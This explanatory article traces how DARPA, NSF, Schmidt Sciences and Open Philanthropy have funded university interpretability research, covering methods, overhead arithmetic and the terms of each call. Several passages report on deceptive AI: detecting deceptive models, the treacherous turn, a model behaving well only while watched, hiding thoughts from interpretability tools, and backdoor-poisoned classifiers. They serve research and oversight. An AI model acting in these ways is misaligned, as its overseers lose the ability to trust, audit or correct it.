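# Government and philanthropic grants for university research on AI interpretability

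## How research grants work and why funders pay for interpretability

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour in terms people can understand, often by examining the model's internals. Some companies that build large models do this research, as do universities, which depend on outside money for it. Since 2016, the universities' funders have included DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the UK AI Security Institute, and two philanthropic bodies, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

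Interpretability research exists because developers do not write a neural network's rules by hand. They design a training process that adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can read them all and can record the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers do not by themselves explain how the network works. White-box methods use weights or activations, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs.

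### Explainable AI, probing and mechanistic interpretability

Explainable AI (XAI) is the older research programme on giving users reasons for a system's individual decisions. Many of its methods, such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes how some image models recognise fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If such a model labelled a photograph "fish", one of these methods could shade the pixels that counted most, and the shading might fall on a pair of human hands. The user would then know that the decision rested on poor evidence, but not how the network gets from fingers to "fish" or what it would do with a fish on a slab of ice.

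Probing looks for a chosen concept inside a model. For example, a researcher collects a thousand statements, half of them true, feeds them to a language model and records the activations. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations, and tests it on new statements. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap between correlation and cause among the field's open problems. The probe may also have learned to measure length if the false statements happen to be shorter.

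Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained network has learned. The standard small example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on sums of this kind and worked out that it turned numbers into angles, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract 12. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 and 5 becomes 150. Together they make 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network adds the angles using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), where w is the angle per unit. It then favours the answer c for which cos(w(a+b−c)) is largest, which happens exactly when c is the correct sum.

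Language models are much harder to take apart. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally and that may be spread over many neurons. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many separate features. A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe the procedure as three steps: decompose the network, hypothesise what each part does, and test the hypothesis. One possible test is model steering, which means intervening on the model's internals to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

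The categories of interpretability research are not sharply defined. Sharkey and colleagues classify probing as mechanistic interpretability, as the approach that starts with a concept instead of a component, but they acknowledge that other writers use the word "mechanistic" differently. A funder that asks simply for "interpretability" can therefore expect proposals for heat maps, probes and circuits.

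### What a university group has to pay for

Most grant money pays for people. In a sample budget for a biomedical laboratory, the Association of American Universities' *Breaking Down the Costs of Federal Research at Universities* (2022) allocates $305,000 of $450,000 in direct spending to salaries for the lead scientist, staff, postdocs and students. An interpretability group needs computing power instead of laboratory supplies. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet normally return only the models' outputs, so white-box work requires a model with downloadable weights and enough graphics processors (GPUs) to run it. Training SAEs on the recorded activations adds to the cost. Companies and independent laboratories can afford this, and they employ much of the field. The Sharkey review lists 29 authors, nine of them with a university affiliation.

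Outside funding takes several forms. In an investigator-led grant, a professor proposes a question and the funder decides whether to fund it. In a targeted call for proposals, often called a request for proposals (RFP), the funder chooses the question first and invites applications. Philanthropies strongly favour calls. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals, and Schmidt Sciences rules them out in its *FAQs*.

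Governments can also fund research through contracts, under which an agency buys research for its own use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards*, a grant instead serves a public purpose, and the agency stays mostly out of the work. A cooperative agreement has the same public purpose, but the agency takes a substantial part in the project. A fellowship pays a person, typically a student or postdoc, who then has some freedom to choose a topic and a supervisor. A funder can also give computing instead of cash, either as time on its own GPUs or as credits for a company's models.

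### What is left of a million dollars

Part of a grant pays for the university's overheads, such as buildings, electricity and compliance staff. These are called indirect costs, and American universities negotiate a rate for them with the federal government. Yale's rate is 67%, according to *Yale Challenges NSF's Indirect Cost Cap* (Ayele, 2026). Northeastern, home to one of the better-known academic interpretability groups, had a 60% rate for on-campus research in fiscal year 2024, according to its student newspaper, The Huntington News. A 60% rate adds 60 cents to each dollar of direct spending, so it takes less than 60% of the grant.

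When a funder pays indirect costs as a percentage of direct costs, the amount left for research is the total award divided by one plus that rate. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* caps universities at 10% of direct costs, so a $1,000,000 award leaves at least 1,000,000/1.10, or about $909,000. A rate of 55% on all direct costs would leave 1,000,000/1.55, or about $645,000. Schmidt Sciences also caps indirect costs at 10%, but of the whole award, which leaves at least $900,000.

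Federal indirect cost rates add less to a grant than the 55% line suggests, because they don't apply to tuition, fellowships, equipment, or anything beyond the first $50,000 of each sum passed on to a partner institution. In the Association of American Universities' sample budget, only $365,000 of the $450,000 in direct costs counts, so a 50% rate yields $182,500 in indirect costs, about 29% of the total grant. The last row below applies a 55% rate to a budget with the same mix.

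| Rule applied to a $1,000,000 award | Overhead | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct costs (Coefficient Giving) | $91,000 | $909,000 |
| 10% of the whole award (Schmidt Sciences) | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| 55% of all direct costs | $355,000 | $645,000 |
| 55%, with exemptions as in the sample budget | $308,000 | $692,000 |

Universities normally charge no overhead on a GPU server that costs $10,000 or more, because it counts as equipment, but they charge the full rate on a postdoc's salary. Two interpretability groups with identical federal awards can therefore have quite different amounts left for research after overhead, depending on whether they buy machines or hire people.

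A low cap on indirect costs buys the funder more research per dollar, but the university must then find other money for expenses such as heating the building. Michael Crair, Yale's vice provost for research, summed up the universities' case to Ayele: "Indirect costs are research costs." In 2025, NSF announced a 15% ceiling and universities sued. A federal judge struck the ceiling down that June. A court also blocked a cap on Pentagon research money, and in August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had brought the case (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research funds*).

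### How a funder can shape the research

Overhead rules affect how much research happens, but a funder can also influence which research happens in at least eight ways: its list of topics, exclusions, selection criteria, choice of reviewers, eligibility rules, grant duration, the computing it provides, and renewal terms.

A funder's list of topics is the most visible way it steers research, but its exclusions may have more effect. The Sharkey review, which Apollo Research compiled on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, sets out five goals for the field: monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, modifying their internals, predicting their behaviour in new situations, improving how they train and run, and extracting knowledge from them. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for interpretability proposals invites work only on the first two, and only where it bears on deceptive behaviour. A project on predicting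 how a model will generalise qualifies only if it also measures an effect on detecting or steering deception. Research that only improves sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is also out of scope.

Selection criteria also affect how a team does its research. In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights. A baseline is the simpler method that a new method has to beat. The team must therefore build a good black-box competitor to its own method and report the result even if the competitor wins.

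Funders differ in who applies their criteria. Schmidt Sciences uses its own staff and external reviewers. At Open Philanthropy, a staff member investigated each potential grant and wrote up the case for it, so one person's judgement of the field could strongly influence the decision. American agencies often send scientific proposals to subject experts for merit review. A rule that the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed in May 2026 would also have senior appointees check that discretionary awards, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress was still blocking the planned rules in mid-November, judging by Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned*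 (2026).

Eligibility rules decide who may compete. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 joint call that Schmidt Sciences administers, bars companies from leading a project and requires independent researchers to find a nonprofit host. Overhead rules can also exclude applicants, since a university that will not accept a 10% overhead rate cannot take the money. According to APLU's *Summary of Uniform Guidance Issues*, the proposed federal rule would tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates when all else is equal.

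A grant's length and renewal terms affect which problems researchers choose. The Schmidt interpretability call pays for one to three years, less than an American doctorate usually takes, so a student on such a grant needs a second source of money or a project that finishes early. In the joint call, Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, each dependent on progress. This keeps a funder from paying for a failed project, but it also makes risky work less attractive to a professor with salaries to cover. It also conflicts with the rule at some universities that a postdoc's whole term must be funded before hiring starts. In such cases, Schmidt Sciences will pay several years in advance if the university can prove the requirement. The proposed federal rule would instead let agencies end an award whenever they judge that doing so is in their interest.

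Computing support is probably the least noticed way that funders shape research. Applicants to the Schmidt interpretability call choose between money for computing and access to the foundation's own machines, and they can also get help from software engineers and credits with the companies that sell frontier models. Those credits usually buy only model outputs, so a group with plenty of credits and no GPUs will drift towards black-box studies, whatever it proposed.

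### Four reasons for paying

Funders have justified this spending in four ways, and each implies a different test of success.

The oldest reason for funding interpretability is users' trust, the main idea behind DARPA's Explainable AI programme. People should be able to rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which is hard if it gives no reasons. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that understanding AI systems would allow their use in safety-critical and ethically sensitive settings. On this view, explanations should be tested by whether users make better decisions with them than without them. But an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, which would lead users to trust the system more when they should trust it less.

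Of the reasons to fund interpretability, catching failures that tests miss is the one most closely tied to AI safety. Testers see a model's behaviour only on the inputs they thought to try, and a misleading answer can look just like an honest one. Schmidt Sciences counts behaviour as deceptive when a model's words or actions conflict with what it internally represents as true, or as the best thing to do. If that definition is right, outputs alone will not always show whether a model is being deceptive. The foundation calls probing the best current method for detecting such behaviour, but concedes in the same document that nobody has a universal detector. The call's demand for baselines is important because the main question is whether activations reveal anything that a careful black-box examiner could not find out.

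Military and intelligence agencies have a narrower need for assurance about a particular system before they rely on it in an operation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that if experts cannot explain why a model produced a given output, they cannot easily predict its behaviour, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. Much of this need overlaps with the aims of building trust and catching failures. But here the customer is an institution rather than an ordinary user, the system may come from a contractor, and an enemy may be trying to fool it.

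The last reason is scientific understanding for its own sake. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers can examine and alter an artificial network far more freely than biologists can a brain. They also ask what people might learn about protein folding from a model that already predicts protein structures well. This rationale requires the least of a project in the short run. The clock-arithmetic result satisfies it fully, even though nobody needed a neural network for that task.

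## Explainable AI as the fundable goal, 2016–2021

DARPA made explainable AI a major subject of funded university research through a single four-year programme, XAI. It issued the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), in August 2016, and the research teams worked from May 2017 until 2021.

DARPA's case for the programme started with older AI systems, which reasoned with symbols and rules that people could more or less read. These systems could print a trace of their steps as an explanation, but they cost too much to build and broke down in messy real situations. The machine-learning systems that replaced them worked much better but were far harder to understand. DARPA expected the armed forces to work alongside such systems and doubted that people could manage them without explanations. The same military argument appeared again in the 2026 AI Forge call.

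### An explanation for someone with a decision to make

DARPA had in mind end users who depend on a system's output. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the agency specified that these users know the subject matter well but are not experts in machine learning. One example was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate but raises many false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which items deserve more time. Another was a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous vehicle in future missions.

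An explanation can serve such a user without describing how the network computes anything. Suppose a system flags a lorry in a video as suspicious. If the analyst knows that the system reacted to the way two men were loading the lorry, and that it is unreliable in poor light, that may be enough to ignore a flag raised at night. Reverse-engineering modular addition, by contrast, gave researchers a full account of the algorithm, but there was no user who needed it to make a decision.

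DARPA sketched three strategies, and only "deep explanation" dealt mainly with the insides of neural networks, such as by attaching concepts to their nodes. "Interpretable models" meant replacing the opaque model with a more structured one, such as a short list of rules. "Model induction" treated the model as a black box. Researchers would vary the inputs, watch the outputs and fit a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way, as LIME does. DARPA added that such methods might use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning. A rationalisation can be useful to an analyst even if it has little to do with what the network computed.

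The programme's name reflected this priority. David Gunning and David Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations. Gunning created and first managed the programme, and Aha worked on its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory. They also thought the older systems had fallen short partly because summarising a system's inner workings does not sufficiently explain it.

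### Eleven teams and no grants

DARPA ruled out grants and instead offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and "other transactions", which are agreements outside the usual procurement rules. Recipients had to report monthly on progress and spending, attend six programme reviews, host a DARPA visit at least once a year and hand over their source code. DARPA also refused to fund research that would mainly produce gradual improvements. An ordinary NSF grant gives a professor much more freedom.

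DARPA's call provided for "multiple awards" but gave no total, and Gunning and Aha's account of the programme contains no budget either. DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. Universities led seven of the eleven: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Rutgers, Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Dallas. Companies and research institutes led the other four, each with university partners.

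The teams could work on data analysis, autonomous systems, or both, and their approaches were very different. Charles River Analytics, a company working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown, ran experiments that added or removed a concept and measured the effect on a pedestrian detector. Carnegie Mellon looked for the training data that had most influenced an agent's choices. Rutgers used theories of teaching to pick the few examples that would best show a person how a model had reached its answer.

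### What the user studies found

DARPA wanted the systems tested on people, and Gunning and Aha described four experimental conditions: the new system with all its explanations, with only some of them, with none, and a control in which people used a leading system that couldn't give explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations add. The control is needed because a system built to be explainable might be less accurate, and good explanations wouldn't make up for worse answers.

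Researchers rated the explanations against set criteria and asked users how satisfied they were. They also tested whether users could predict the system's behavior, did their task better, and trusted the system appropriately. Trust is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a system correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A user who always agrees with it scores 80. If explanations lead the user to overrule 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, the score rises to 90. If explanations only persuade the user to keep agreeing, the score stays at 80, even if the user reports trusting the system more.

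DARPA had planned for every team to face common test problems in the last 30 months, but the evaluators decided they would learn more from a wide range of problems. They instead scored each team's user study on the quality of its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. This probably improved the experiments, but DARPA lost the chance to rank the methods against each other. The psychology team was also supposed to build a computational model that would predict which explanations work, but this proved too hard, and the team produced descriptive models instead.

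Matt Turek, who became programme manager in 2019, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, while the other 10,800 worked through it alone, for example on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. DARPA had originally planned to test on people with average expertise in the problem domain. Few crowd workers are intelligence analysts, so the large total is weaker evidence about DARPA's intended users than it might appear.

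Turek reported, without effect sizes, that explanations helped under certain conditions. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions, though preference is the weakest kind of success. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases, which supports DARPA's original argument. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

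Results varied across projects. SRI International's early studies found that combining visual and verbal explanations substantially improved users' performance. Oregon State compared four configurations of two kinds of explanation, heat maps and accounts of the rewards an agent expected, and found that none was clearly best. In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists checked scans for collapsed lungs with the help of examples the system had chosen. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition. Anticipating its answers is useful for deciding when to rely on it, but radiologists also need to get the diagnosis right.

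Berkeley's team found that letting users give a self-driving system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Another of the team's techniques checked whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence it had used in training. It corrected some of the classifier's mistakes, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Results like this weakened DARPA's initial assumption that there was a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

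The project closest to AI safety was a Carnegie Mellon tool that helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than existing automated detectors.

DARPA's insistence on human testing did not become the norm in the wider field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later found that researchers often publish explainable-AI methods without testing them on people. In a talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow complained that researchers now have many technical measures of explanations, such as complexity or consistency, and define and apply them differently. DARPA's call had cited a paper Stumpf co-wrote as its example of a basic explanation interface.

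### Who paid for the dissection of networks

Some university researchers were looking inside neural networks before DARPA's teams began work. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked whether individual units in an image-recognition network represent things people have names for. Bau and Zhou were in Antonio Torralba's laboratory at MIT.

The method treats each unit as if someone had trained it to find one concept. The group assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to lamps, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they kept only the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then measured how well these places overlapped with each concept. The score is the area that the unit and the concept share, divided by the total area that either covers:

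IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

Here M is the region the unit picks out in an image, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. If a unit picks out 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two regions overlap in 100, the score is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues counted any unit scoring above 0.04 as a detector, so this one would just qualify as a lamp detector.

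Their main experiment applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer. A rotation mixes the units' values without losing information, and the rest of the network can reverse it, so the network classifies images exactly as well as before. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The network had therefore learned the match between units and concepts, and that match would not appear in other representations of the same information. Human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for the last layer, against 91% of labels written by people.

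*GAN Dissection* (2018) extended the idea to image-generating networks and moved from labelling units to changing them. This was model steering, which funders did not ask for until several years later. In one network, the researchers spent about ten minutes finding 20 of 512 units that produced visible flaws. Switching these off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The same method erased people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only shrank the tables and chairs. The researchers could also add doors to buildings, but never to the sky.

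In the acknowledgements of their first paper, Bau and colleagues credited NSF award 1524817, to Torralba. They did not mention DARPA's XAI programme, whose teams started work a month after the paper appeared. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), credits both.

| Work | NSF awards | DARPA XAI award | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
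| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | 1524817 | None | Naval research fellowship, MIT initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Facebook fellowship |
| *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* | 1524817, 1532591 | FA8750-18-C-0004 | As above |
| *GAN Dissection* | 1524817, 1447476 | FA8750-18-C000, apparently a misprint of the number above | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Nvidia |

The acknowledgements don't show how much each funder paid, but the order of events suggests that NSF and the navy supported the idea and DARPA adopted it. The C in the DARPA number marks a contract. Gunning and Aha list MIT as a partner in a team led by the defence company Raytheon BBN, so the money may well have reached the laboratory through that company. Raytheon BBN wanted to turn labelled units into sentences for a user, such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".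 Bau had supplied a way to label the units, and his later NSF grants include one for a shared research platform.

### NSF's ordinary awards and Fairness in AI

Award 1524817 was titled "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations". Torralba had long received NSF money for computer vision. Neurotree, a website that traces academic careers, lists an earlier award, from 2008 to 2013, for a system to recognise objects and scenes. Under investigator-led funding of this kind, a professor who works on recognition can become curious about what a recogniser has learned and study it without a funding call for interpretability.

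Funding could also come from grants even less related to interpretability. Aude Oliva, another of the MIT authors, won an NSF award to study how the brain encodes memorable images. It was one of 16 in a $13.1 million initiative, according to MIT CSAIL's *NSF's $13.1 million brain-research initiative includes Aude Oliva's work on memorability*. Her award is probably 1532591, which the journal version credits to Oliva and Torralba.

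NSF did name explainability as a topic in Fairness in AI, a targeted programme it launched with Amazon in 2019. Each promised up to $10 million over three years, and Amazon had no part in choosing the winners. The programme listed explainability alongside transparency, accountability and ways to reduce bias. The explanations were for a different person from DARPA's analyst, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software, who wants to know whether the decision was fair and usually has no power to overrule it.

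### What the money did not ask for

None of DARPA's measures directly tested whether an explanation matched the network's computation. The closest one tested whether users could predict the system's behaviour, and the radiologists did well at that after seeing a few examples. An explanation could pass this test even if it was wrong about how the network worked.

DARPA was worried about misplaced trust in a tool that makes mistakes, so the explanations could come from the system itself. It did not ask how to examine a system that might mislead its users, whose explanations could be deceptive too.

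Of the work funded here, Network Dissection came closest to reverse-engineering, but it fell well short. It labelled single units but could not recognise a concept that several units represent together, a limitation acknowledged in the journal version. It also did not show how one unit's output feeds into the next to produce an answer. DARPA's call did not rule out research on that question, but a team doing it would still have had to show that the work helped an analyst decide which alarms to ignore.

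## Open Philanthropy's call to reverse-engineer neural networks, 2021–2022

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy offered to fund research into how a neural network's parts combine to produce an answer, even if no user needed the result to make a decision. DARPA's teams had little reason to do this work. The offer was part of a wider call for proposals on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call and posted it on the web forum LessWrong as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. It had four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, making AI truthful and honest, and interpretability. Chris Olah wrote the interpretability part. He had led the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal Distill on reverse-engineering image classifiers,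 and had recently co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's safety rationale was much more drastic than DARPA's. In *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Beckstead and Bergal called it plausible that later this century AI systems would do most productive work more cheaply than people. They worried that systems more capable than humans might acquire undesirable objectives and seek power to pursue them, leaving people with little or no influence over the future. They added that these views might not be those of the whole organisation. Unlike DARPA, they also worried about a system that deceives the people evaluating it.

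### Problems that nobody thought to test for

Olah's *Interpretability* divided the safety failures of neural networks into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem or see it in the model's behaviour. If they worry that a chatbot will insult people, they can provoke it in many ways, count the insults and train the model to stop. An unknown problem is one they did not think to test for. For example, the chatbot might give worse financial advice to people who mention their religion.

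Anticipating a problem may not be enough either, because a model can behave well on the kind of data it was trained on and then fail on unfamiliar data. Olah's extreme case was the "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a model understands its training well enough to behave only until training ends and then pursues other goals. In Bostrom's example, testers keep an AI in a closed environment until it seems friendly. An unfriendly AI that understood this would also act friendly to get out, so more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident but no safer.

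Olah's proposed solution drew on ordinary software development, where programmers test each other's code and also read it. A payment program that sends money to a stranger only on 29 February would pass every test that used another date, but a reviewer could catch the fault by reading the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to assembly instructions, the low-level commands that a processor carries out. If researchers could turn those parameters back into algorithms that people understand, auditors could look for dangerous behaviour before it happened.

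The comparison has a weakness, because an ordinary program usually starts as readable code that a person wrote, and reverse engineering can try to recover that code. Nobody wrote a readable version of a trained network, and one may not exist. Olah acknowledged that the case for eventually understanding a whole network relied heavily on the assumption that humans can understand every feature in it.

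Olah cited an analysis of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, as evidence that looking inside a neural network can reveal surprises. Researchers had found neurons related to race, gender, age, religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and other personal characteristics. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most work on bias had looked at a few categories such as race and gender, so this analysis gave auditors more to check. The analysis did not establish how often these neurons affect decisions about real people, which would still take ordinary testing.

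### What would count as understanding a network

Olah wanted methods that map a network's parameters to understandable algorithms and that work on standard, widely used networks. He preferred a rigorous understanding of something narrow to a loose account of a whole model. The methods could take a lot of effort, but that effort could not grow exponentially with model size. They also had to be able to find algorithms that nobody expected.

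That last requirement rules out much earlier work. Network Dissection, for example, could not discover concepts outside its fixed list, and probes have the same limitation. Both methods can help with known problems, but Olah's call was mainly about unknown ones.

The long-term ambition was a general method for understanding networks of any size. As a milestone on the way, Olah proposed fully understanding a single modern network, which nobody had done for any non-trivial one, and suggested three ways to judge success:

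- **Proof by induction.** Researchers have a theory of what every neuron does. Taking the theories for one layer as given, they show that the weights really do compute the features they have proposed for the next layer. The same procedure might then verify some safety claims.
- **An explanation for every parameter.** In the image classifier InceptionV1, a wheel detector feeds into a car detector. The connecting weights should be positive at the bottom of the car detector's view and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. A stronger theory would predict such weights before anyone looked at them.
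- **Rebuilding by hand.** Researchers write the weights themselves, using only their theory of how the network works, and get a network that does the same thing.

Olah thought researchers had roughly met all three for one small part of InceptionV1, the circuits that detect curves. InceptionV1 was also by far the closest to being fully reverse-engineered, with about 30% of its neurons understood. That figure is less encouraging if those neurons were the easy ones. A network designed to be interpretable would also count towards the goal, as long as it performed as well as an ordinary network and was as easy to train.

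Olah also listed questions directly relevant to safety: what controls whether a language model produces true or false statements, how it stores facts, whether it represents the beliefs and emotions of the people in a conversation, and whether it is deliberately deceiving them. One possible definition of deception was producing a statement that the model internally represents as false. Schmidt Sciences adopted a similar idea in its 2026 call.

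Olah's remaining question was whether meta-learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, involves mesa-optimisation. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

### Finding circuits and scaling up

Olah's first suggested direction was to find more features and circuits with the existing tools. This was a low-risk way into the field, because a newcomer could reliably find something new and interesting. Olah also feared that interpretability research could describe things that don't correspond to anything inside the network, and thought that expressing claims in terms of circuits was a good check against this. Features often recur across models, so each one found would also make later models easier to study.

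The difficulty was that language models were far larger than any circuit researchers had reverse-engineered. The largest such circuit, the curve circuit, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-J, one of the public language models that Open Philanthropy suggested to applicants, has about six billion, or 120,000 times as many. If researchers understood a circuit the size of the curve circuit every day, they would need more than 300 years to cover GPT-J, even if the model divided neatly into such pieces.

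Olah therefore asked researchers to look for structure that would reduce the work. The main precedent was equivariance, where many neurons do the same thing in different orientations, sizes or colours. Once researchers understand a detector for vertical curves, they largely understand the detectors for tilted ones. In the early layers of image networks, equivariance can simplify circuits by a factor of up to 50. Olah wondered whether language models contain similar families of neurons, perhaps one large family that stores facts and varies along a few measurable dimensions.

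Another possibility was that networks divide into parts and auditors need to inspect only some of them. Olah's hypothetical example of a great success was a group of neurons that did all of a model's social reasoning but made up only 0.1% of the model. Any evidence that the model was trying to mislead people would be in those neurons. For a model the size of GPT-J, that would cut the search from six billion parameters to about six million, still 120 times the size of the curve circuit. An auditor would also have to show that the other 99.9% could not do any social reasoning, which may be harder.

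One of Olah's smaller suggestions was "model diffing", in which researchers might study only what changed in a new model, as programmers usually do when reviewing a new version of a program. Olah also wanted to know what happens inside a network when a slightly larger version suddenly becomes much better at a task such as arithmetic, since a safety problem might appear just as abruptly.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

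A circuit is straightforward to read only if each neuron represents one concept. Olah gave the example of an auditor looking for gender bias. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, that is fairly clear evidence of bias. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to wheels, women and trees, and another to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the connection between them might encode a stereotype, or it might reflect only that cars have wheels.

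One theory was that models need to represent more features than they have neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. This is because two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√512, or 0.044, where 0 is a perfect right angle. A network can therefore spread each feature across many neurons with only a little interference between features. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

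If the theory is right, a polysemantic network resembles a larger, cleaner network folded on itself. Olah asked whether researchers could unfold such a network, measure polysemanticity without human judges, or train networks with less of it. Sparse autoencoders later became the best-known attempt at unfolding.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, replied on 5 November 2021 in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. He agreed almost entirely with Olah but cautioned that he was not an expert. He worried that a powerful AI might deliberately do something destructive. With a reasonably complete account of how a network thinks, people could tell if it was behaving well only because it knew they were watching.

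Christiano also saw a danger in using interpretability during training. If developers penalise a model whenever their tools detect a bad thought, training will tend to find ways to hide the thought from those tools. Even then, interpretability would still be valuable as an early warning, since many of its uses involve less optimisation against the tools.

The reply differed from Olah's text mainly on scale. Olah said that proposals on larger models were of particular interest. Christiano thought the bottleneck was that researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well, and that they should mostly stop worrying about scale until they did. If people learned to do this well, a computer could probably automate the steps efficiently enough for the largest models. Christiano would reconsider if researchers had taken apart many small circuits without the work getting any easier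 or teaching them anything general.

The curve circuit shows why the difference matters. In a preliminary experiment, the Circuits researchers had switched off a set of curve-detecting neurons, which reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%. When they put a hand-written version in their place, it recovered about half of the loss. Christiano thought this was the right kind of experiment, and the most exciting part of the Circuits work, but raised several objections to the result:

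- The sample was small enough for noise to account for some of the effect.
- Setting neurons to zero may do unusual damage to a network that has never had to work without them. If so, a crude substitute that only gets the neurons' average behaviour right might also recover half the loss.
- Curves may be among the easiest things to understand, and replacing a random neuron could be much harder.

Christiano proposed to "finish the job" on curve detectors. The hand-written version ignored colour, for example, which was an obvious thing to fix. Its builders had also kept to the original network's architecture, though any efficient program that did the same work would have been nearly as informative. A replacement that performed at least as well as the original would be far stronger evidence than one that got halfway. Christiano recommended this as a first project for newcomers, though it would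 be hard and other researchers might not give it enough credit.

Christiano was also sceptical of the emphasis on polysemanticity. In a powerful system, neurons may have so many roles that asking what one means is like asking what a single transistor in a computer means. Researchers could still try to write an algorithm they understood that performed as well as the network, without a neat explanation of each neuron. But Christiano had expected existing networks to be very polysemantic, and conceded that the successful replacement of some circuits with single-meaning ones suggested things might stay simpler for longer.

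The disagreement mattered for grantmaking because, on Christiano's view, the best proposals might be to study a single neuron for two years and publish very little. A university group with students who need papers would find that hard to propose, even to a funder that wanted it.

### The terms

In *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy’s AI alignment RFP*, Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, for comments on an early draft of its request for proposals. In the draft, it offered up to $750,000 for two years, asked for project descriptions of up to ten pages and set a deadline of 1 December 2021. In the final version, it raised the limit to $1 million, cut the description to between two and five pages and moved the deadline to 10 January 2022, which it later extended by a week.

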